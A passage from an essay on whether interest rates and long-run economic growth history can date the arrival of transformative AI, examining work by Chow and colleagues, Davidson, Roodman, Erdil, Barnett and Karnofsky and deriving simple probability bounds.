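Investors also make forecasts indirectly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer, or dead, in ten years. If they saved less, there would be less money to lend, and borrowers would have to pay higher interest.

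A standard equation in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is expected growth. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% implies 31%. The real US rate on 30-year loans averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain borrowed for 50 years at a real rate of minus 2.4%.

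Nobody is certain of an explosion, and uncertainty weakens the signal considerably. An extra dollar is worth very little in a future where everyone is enormously rich, so that future has little influence on the price of a bond. If investors give a probability p to explosive growth or extinction within the T years before a bond matures, the equation implies that the bond's annual rate rises by at most

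−ln(1 − p) / T

For an even chance within ten years, the rise is 6.9 percentage points. The US ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so if markets had priced in that chance, the rate without any prospect of transformative AI would have been minus 5.3%. That is hard to believe, which supports Chow and colleagues' conclusion that markets were rejecting timelines of under ten years. For an even chance within thirty years, the rise is at most 2.3 points, and the 30-year rate without that prospect would have been about minus 0.7%. Long-term rates had been below zero earlier that year, so the market evidence against an explosion by 2052 was much weaker.

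These rates reflect what investors believed at about the time ChatGPT came out. If the 30-year rate has since risen by one percentage point only because investors changed their beliefs about AI, the same formula implies that they now see at least a 26% chance of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years. But government borrowing and an ageing population also affect interest rates and could easily cause a one-point change.

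Past data support the link between real interest rates and growth, at least at ordinary growth rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) finds that higher real rates came before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and finds similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But real rates in the original data never went above 5%, so the claim about 30% growth depends on the theory.

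Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If much of it came from new goods, as in Trammell's example of the string quartet, people might want to save to buy them. Saving could also rise if people expected AI to take their jobs and leave them to live off their investments. But they would probably prefer shares in AI companies to bonds, so this need not keep bond rates low.

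The argument from extinction seems weaker than the one from growth. Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end has to repay the loan if it doesn't, so even a pessimist has reason to be careful. Chow and colleagues cite evidence that people invest less when they expect to die young. For example, those who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a personal illness differs from a disputed forecast about AI, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how the risk of human extinction affects interest rates.

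Low rates could also mean that investors are mistaken. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that anyone who thinks investors are wrong can borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising.

Even if investors are right, interest rates don't show when capable AI will arrive. In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that causes world growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. They consider a definition based on AI's ability to do all cognitive tasks, but say the difference doesn't matter for their purposes because such AI would plausibly accelerate growth quickly. This assumes a short deployment lag.

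Low interest rates are compatible with early AGI if explosive growth follows only after a long lag. An investor in 2022 who expected AGI in 2035 and explosive growth in 2055 would have had no reason to avoid a 30-year bond, which would mature in 2052. The same is true of an investor who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 but to go on living and spending much as before until the bond matured.

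## Whether a growth trend limits when AI arrives or only what it does

AI could arrive early even if explosive growth comes late or interest rates are low, as long as the economy responds to AI slowly or weakly. People who have studied the long-run growth curves disagree about whether the curves limit AI's arrival date at all, and much of the disagreement is about why growth accelerated in the past.

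### Davidson's argument that the model presupposes AI

Davidson argues that we should trust a hyperbolic model only while more output leads to more people, or to something else that can do their work. That link broke in rich countries around 1880, and AI that could replace workers would restore it. The model may therefore describe growth after such AI arrives. But it assumes the link already holds, so it can't predict when the link will return.

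An invented example shows why the link matters. Twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much with the same technology, because any number of factories can use the same design. Suppose good ideas get harder to find, so that doubling research improves technology by only 26%. In the old economy, doubling output eventually doubled factories, workers and research, so the economy could then produce 2 × 1.26 = 2.52 times as much. Growth accelerated because each doubling of output led to more than another doubling.

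If extra output no longer brings extra workers, doubling the factories alone might raise output by 32%, so the economy can produce only 1.32 × 1.26 = 1.66 times as much. That is less than double, so growth slows unless an outside source, such as a rising population, sustains it. If firms can build AI workers, the figure returns to 2.52, even though ideas are no easier to find.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, made much the same argument about von Foerster's population curve. Population growth slowed in the 1960s, so the number of researchers grew more slowly, and AI might revive that growth by turning money into researchers. Growth in income per person stopped accelerating in the richest countries around 1900, but world output kept accelerating until about 1960. The dates differ because birth rates fell in rich countries first.

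Roodman's equation has only one variable, GWP, so it contains no explicit assumption about population. Davidson's reading comes from the larger model behind it, in which output feeds back into labour, capital and technology. That model can produce hyperbolic growth with a constant population, but only with parameter values that fit the last hundred years poorly. "Presupposes" is therefore a little strong, though the criticism holds for any realistic version of the model.

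It is less certain that population explains the steady growth of the past century. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If population growth drives income growth, one might expect income growth to have slowed too. Davidson's explanation can still hold, because the number of researchers kept growing exponentially as more people went into research. But Davidson is only about 75% confident that population growth is the ultimate cause.

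Roodman suggests that the steady growth could instead be a temporary deviation from acceleration, lasting a century or so. In that case the old curve would still help date the next acceleration, though it wouldn't show that AI was the cause. But Yakovenko finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700, and followed other curves for much longer before that. This is some reason for caution, since a hyperbola that fits one era may stop fitting when conditions change.

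Some newer models make Davidson's assumption explicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes one from 2026 in which AI can already do research and development as well as a person. The variable that grows is the AI's computational efficiency, not world output. The model can't be used to predict when AI will reach human level at research, because it assumes AI already has.

### Kokotajlo's comparison with temperature

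Kokotajlo compares dating AI from gross world product to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Burning fuel causes warming, so anyone who wants to predict fuel use should study prices, power stations and car sales. Likewise, if AI will cause the acceleration in growth, a forecaster should study AI.

If anything, the comparison overstates how much the growth curve reveals about when AI will arrive. Today's temperatures reflect the fuel people have burned, so a temperature record reveals something about fuel use. But Roodman's data end in 2019 and contain no effect of transformative AI. A closer comparison would be someone in 1700 using past temperatures to predict when people would start burning coal on an industrial scale.

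Still, an effect can be evidence about its cause. If we knew that world growth would pass 30% in 2050, we would think powerful AI much more likely to arrive before then. But we have to extrapolate growth in 2050 from the past trend, and the extrapolation is only as good as our reasons for expecting that trend to continue.

### Erdil's prior and Barnett's reply

Ege Erdil thinks growth history gives a real, if rough, starting probability. His growth-mode calculation, which used no information about AI, gave a 14% chance that a new mode would begin within two doublings of world output, or about forty years from 2022. That is odds of roughly one to six. Evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

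new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a switch is near / its probability if a switch is not near)

Evidence that is three times as likely if a switch is near as if it is not would raise the probability of a near switch from 14% to about 33%. Raising it to 50% would take evidence that is about six times as likely.

In 2022, Erdil agreed with forecasts such as Cotra's about which future best matched the evidence. To him, AI looked most like what one would expect two to five doublings before a switch. But he thought forecasters were treating the best match as the most probable future, without allowing for how rare switches have been.

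Epoch AI used Erdil's method to produce calendar dates in a review of AI forecasts. The table compares the method with two others from the review.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's growth modes | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Davidson's estimate from past research effort | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra's estimate from the computing needed to train AI | 8% | 47% | 78% |

The first two rows agree closely, although one uses the history of output and the other uses how long and how hard people have tried to build AI. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both methods tend to give low, slowly rising probabilities. They both estimate how soon something that hasn't happened yet will happen, starting from near ignorance.

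The review lists all these figures as probabilities of transformative or general AI. But it notes that reading Erdil's row this way requires a further assumption, for example about how likely AI is to cause the next growth mode or follow soon after it.

Matthew Barnett replied to Erdil that growth history is mainly evidence for a mechanism. He favours a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which relies on the same loop between people and ideas that Davidson thinks AI could restart. Barnett agreed that simple extrapolation gives only a weak reason to expect explosive growth within a century. But he thought that this history makes such growth more plausible once AI can replace labour, and that direct observations of AI could easily outweigh a prior based on two past switches.

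Kremer tested the mechanism on five regions that had no contact with one another for about ten thousand years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Davidson reports that by 1500 the regions' levels of technology were in the same order as their initial populations. The two orders would match by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions differed in other ways too. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

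Erdil was not persuaded that the record confirms the mechanism. The industrial revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands, although China, India, France and Spain all had more people. This is a fair objection to population as the main explanation for differences between countries, but it is weaker against a model of the whole world, because countries that trade also share ideas.

Erdil became less sure of his model during the discussion. English output grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, and by about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. The earlier rate was already fast for a farming economy, which fits a gradual acceleration better than a sudden switch. Erdil accepted this as evidence against separate growth modes, but he still wouldn't use a hyperbola to predict the next fifty or a hundred years.

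Barnett seems closer to the truth about the date. Six to one is not a very high standard of evidence. A positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people provides evidence of nine to one. AI has advanced enough since 2022 that the evidence for powerful AI could plausibly exceed six to one, although evidence for powerful AI is not necessarily evidence for explosive growth.

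### Whether transformative AI is too extraordinary to expect

Growth history can also be used more modestly, to test an existing forecast. Davidson wrote his 2021 report to find out whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss Cotra's forecast of about an 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100. If economists had good grounds for expecting growth of 3% a year for the rest of the century, they could rule out explosive growth, and with it any AI defined by causing such growth.

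Many economists expect ordinary growth. In Christensen's 2018 survey, which Davidson reviews, every expert was at least 90% sure that average growth in income per person until 2100 would be below 5% a year. The combined forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Average growth of 30% would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability under a normal distribution is essentially zero.

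Davidson doesn't think this settles the question. The survey showed respondents growth data only from the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI, and respondents rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. The formal models economists use for such long forecasts can't settle it either. Most of them assume technology will keep improving at a constant rate, so they imply almost no chance of explosive growth, whatever the evidence about AI.

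The survey also asked about average growth, which is a poor guide to whether growth explodes late in the century. If growth stayed at 2% until 2090 and then ran at 30% for ten years, the average from 2018 to 2100 would be only about 5%. That is less than three standard deviations above the experts' mean rather than twenty-five.

The longer record is a better answer to the objection that 30% growth is too far outside experience. According to Davidson, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Anyone who had ruled out growth rates higher than those already seen would have been wrong each time. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied two estimates, neither of which came from extending the growth curve to a date: a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance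 of more than a third that growth then explodes.

Holden Karnofsky uses the record in the same way in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* He starts from the common reaction that such forecasts are too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. He put the chance of AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

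To see whether these numbers need extraordinary support, Karnofsky looks for simple starting points that ignore the details of AI. One is the short history of AI research, which gives the 20% by 2100 in the table above. Another is economic growth, which looks steady over two centuries but has mostly accelerated over all of history. Karnofsky says he uses Roodman's projection to set the burden of proof, not as his main forecast. He also quotes Roodman's advice to read the projection "loosely", only as a sign that faster growth within a hundred years is plausible.

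Large accelerations in growth have happened before, so the claim that another is coming doesn't need miraculous evidence. But the growth record is consistent with a very wide range of forecasts, because the same is true whether the claim's starting probability is 10% or 50%.

Even this modest use affects dates a little. Karnofsky says that today's steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. The economist William Nordhaus tested US data up to 2014 for signs of an approaching growth explosion. In five of his seven tests, the economy wasn't moving towards one. In the other two, it was moving so slowly that extrapolation put the explosion around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed them for 2050 to 2100. Whether the results should also lower the odds of AI by 2040 depends on how soon AI would affect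 the economy.

### Two bounds on the probability of AI

Simple arithmetic shows how much a growth forecast can limit a forecast of AI. Let P(explosion by t) be the probability that growth explodes by year t, and let q be the share of those explosions that AI would cause. AI has to exist before it can cause anything, so

P(AI by t) ≥ q × P(explosion by t)

This sets a floor. A ceiling comes from asking what AI does once it exists. If AI leads to an explosion within L years with probability r, then

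P(AI by t) ≤ P(explosion by t + L) / r

If Erdil's 14% is the probability of a growth explosion by about 2062, and AI has a 65% chance of being the cause of such an explosion, as Erdil estimates, then the probability that AI arrives by 2062 is at least 14% × 65%, or about 9%.

To find the ceiling, suppose L is ten years. If growth explodes within a decade in nine tenths of the futures where AI arrives by 2052, those explosions must be among the 140. AI can therefore arrive by 2052 in at most about 156 futures (140 divided by 0.9).

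| Chance that AI makes growth explode within L years (r) | Highest possible chance of AI by 2062 minus L |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.58 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 47% |
| Below 0.14 | No limit |

The value of 0.58 is the probability Metaculus users gave to a year of 30% growth within fifteen years of human-level AI. With L at fifteen, the 24% ceiling applies to the probability of AI by 2047. If the value is below 0.14, the formula gives a ceiling above 100%, so the growth forecast doesn't limit the probability of AI.

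The floor and the ceiling apply to different years because AI has to arrive before it can affect growth. If AI always needs some minimum time to affect growth, the floor also applies to an earlier year. With a minimum of five years, for example, AI must arrive by 2057 in at least 9% of futures.

Someone who accepts both q and r can lower the ceiling further, because only 91 of the 140 explosions are due to AI. The ceiling is then 10% for r = 0.9 and 30% for r = 0.3. If q and r are both 1 and the lag is zero, the floor and ceiling are equal, and the probability of AI equals the probability of an explosion. Anyone who takes a date for AI directly from a growth curve is making all three assumptions.

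The bounds are useful only if the 14% doesn't come from a forecast of AI. Erdil's figure meets this condition because it is based on the lengths of past growth modes. Davidson calculated his probability of explosive growth from the chance that AI arrives, so dividing it by r would only return the chance he started with.

Davidson's main argument also weakens the case for the ceiling. If growth can't accelerate until something replaces the old link between output and people, the lengths of past growth modes are poor evidence about when the next explosion will come. The arithmetic would still be correct, but there would be little reason to use 14% as its input.

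### How the definition of AI changes the ceiling

An economic definition of transformative AI almost guarantees that r is close to 1. Erdil defines transformative AI as AI that triggers a new growth mode, which makes r exactly 1 and leaves no lag. The probability of transformative AI by 2062 is then 9%, the probability that AI causes the switch by that year.

Cotra's definition allows slightly more cases in which transformative AI exists without explosive growth. A system counts if it would speed up growth tenfold when used wherever profitable, even if a government keeps it secret or bans its use. It could also take longer than L years to spread. But if such obstacles are rare and short-lived, r might still be 0.9, and a low probability of explosive growth then requires a low probability of transformative AI.

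Under an ability definition, r is a claim about the economy, and people disagree widely about it. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later, and expected the economy to double every year or two after that. Economists who forecast growth of about 3.5% in the 2040s, even after rapid AI progress, presumably have a very low r, so their forecast is compatible with AGI arriving next year.

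Davidson's figures show how easily the two definitions can be confused. He describes Cotra's 80% by 2100 as the probability of AI that drives growth to 20 or 30% a year. In the same report, he puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. If r is 0.9, and ignoring explosions shortly after 2100, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is at most 33%, far below Cotra's 80%. If r is one third, the limit is 90%, and the two forecasts are compatible. They conflict if the AI in Cotra's forecast must speed up growth tenfold, but not if it only has to match human abilities.

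Forecasts based on computing power have a similar gap. An estimate of when a company could afford to train an AGI is a capability date. To present it as the date of an economic transformation, a forecaster also needs a value for r and a lag, which data on computer chips can't provide.

### How evidence about AI changes the forecast

Since AI can be tested directly, forecasters don't have to rely on a growth trend to judge how close it is. Suppose new evidence, such as AI doing advanced research, is ten times as likely if AGI arrives within the forecast period as if it doesn't. The effect of this evidence on the growth forecast depends on r. The table starts from the same 14% chance of an explosion, assumes that AI would cause 65% of explosions, and ignores the lag.

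| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before the evidence | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of AGI after the evidence | 53% | 81% |
| Chance of explosive growth before the evidence | 14% | 14% |
| Chance of explosive growth after the evidence | 50% | 26% |

If AGI usually makes growth explode, evidence that favors AGI by ten to one favors an explosion by about six to one, just enough to meet Erdil's standard. If AGI rarely does so, the same evidence favors an explosion by only about two to one. So two people who agree about AI progress can still disagree about whether it has overturned the growth prior.

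Once AGI exists, the growth trend can no longer help predict when it will arrive, but it may still be evidence about r. In the table, AGI was three times as probable beforehand if r was 0.3 as if r was 0.9. Someone who thought the two values equally likely should favour the lower one by three to one after AGI arrives. Their average estimate of r falls from 60% to 45%, but their probability of explosive growth rises from 14% to about 45% because the necessary AI now exists.

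If growth explosions are rare and AGI arrives early, AGI probably causes explosions less often than we thought. Likewise, someone who trusts a late growth date and then sees capable AI arrive early should expect a longer lag before growth responds.

Davidson could reasonably reject this inference. It assumes that the growth record supports the same 14% whatever the value of r, but Davidson thinks the record provides little evidence about when the old link will return. On that view, r stays the same when AI that can replace workers arrives, and the probability of explosive growth rises to r, which Davidson put at more than a third. Evidence for a low r would have to come from growth models and from what firms do with AI.

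The historical curve might then help to predict what happens after AI arrives. If AI restored the old link at its old strength while the world was growing by 3.1% a year, growth on Roodman's curve would take about fifty years to reach 30% a year. If AI arrived in 2030, explosive growth would therefore come in the early 2080s. That delay would be longer than the time electricity took to transform American factories.

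That is probably too slow, because companies can copy AI systems much faster than people can raise and train children. Researchers may also find it easier to improve AI's abilities than people's. But people may refuse to hand over some tasks, and AI may run into diminishing returns of its own, either of which could slow the process. Davidson lists differences of both kinds and concludes that the new loop could behave very differently from the old one.
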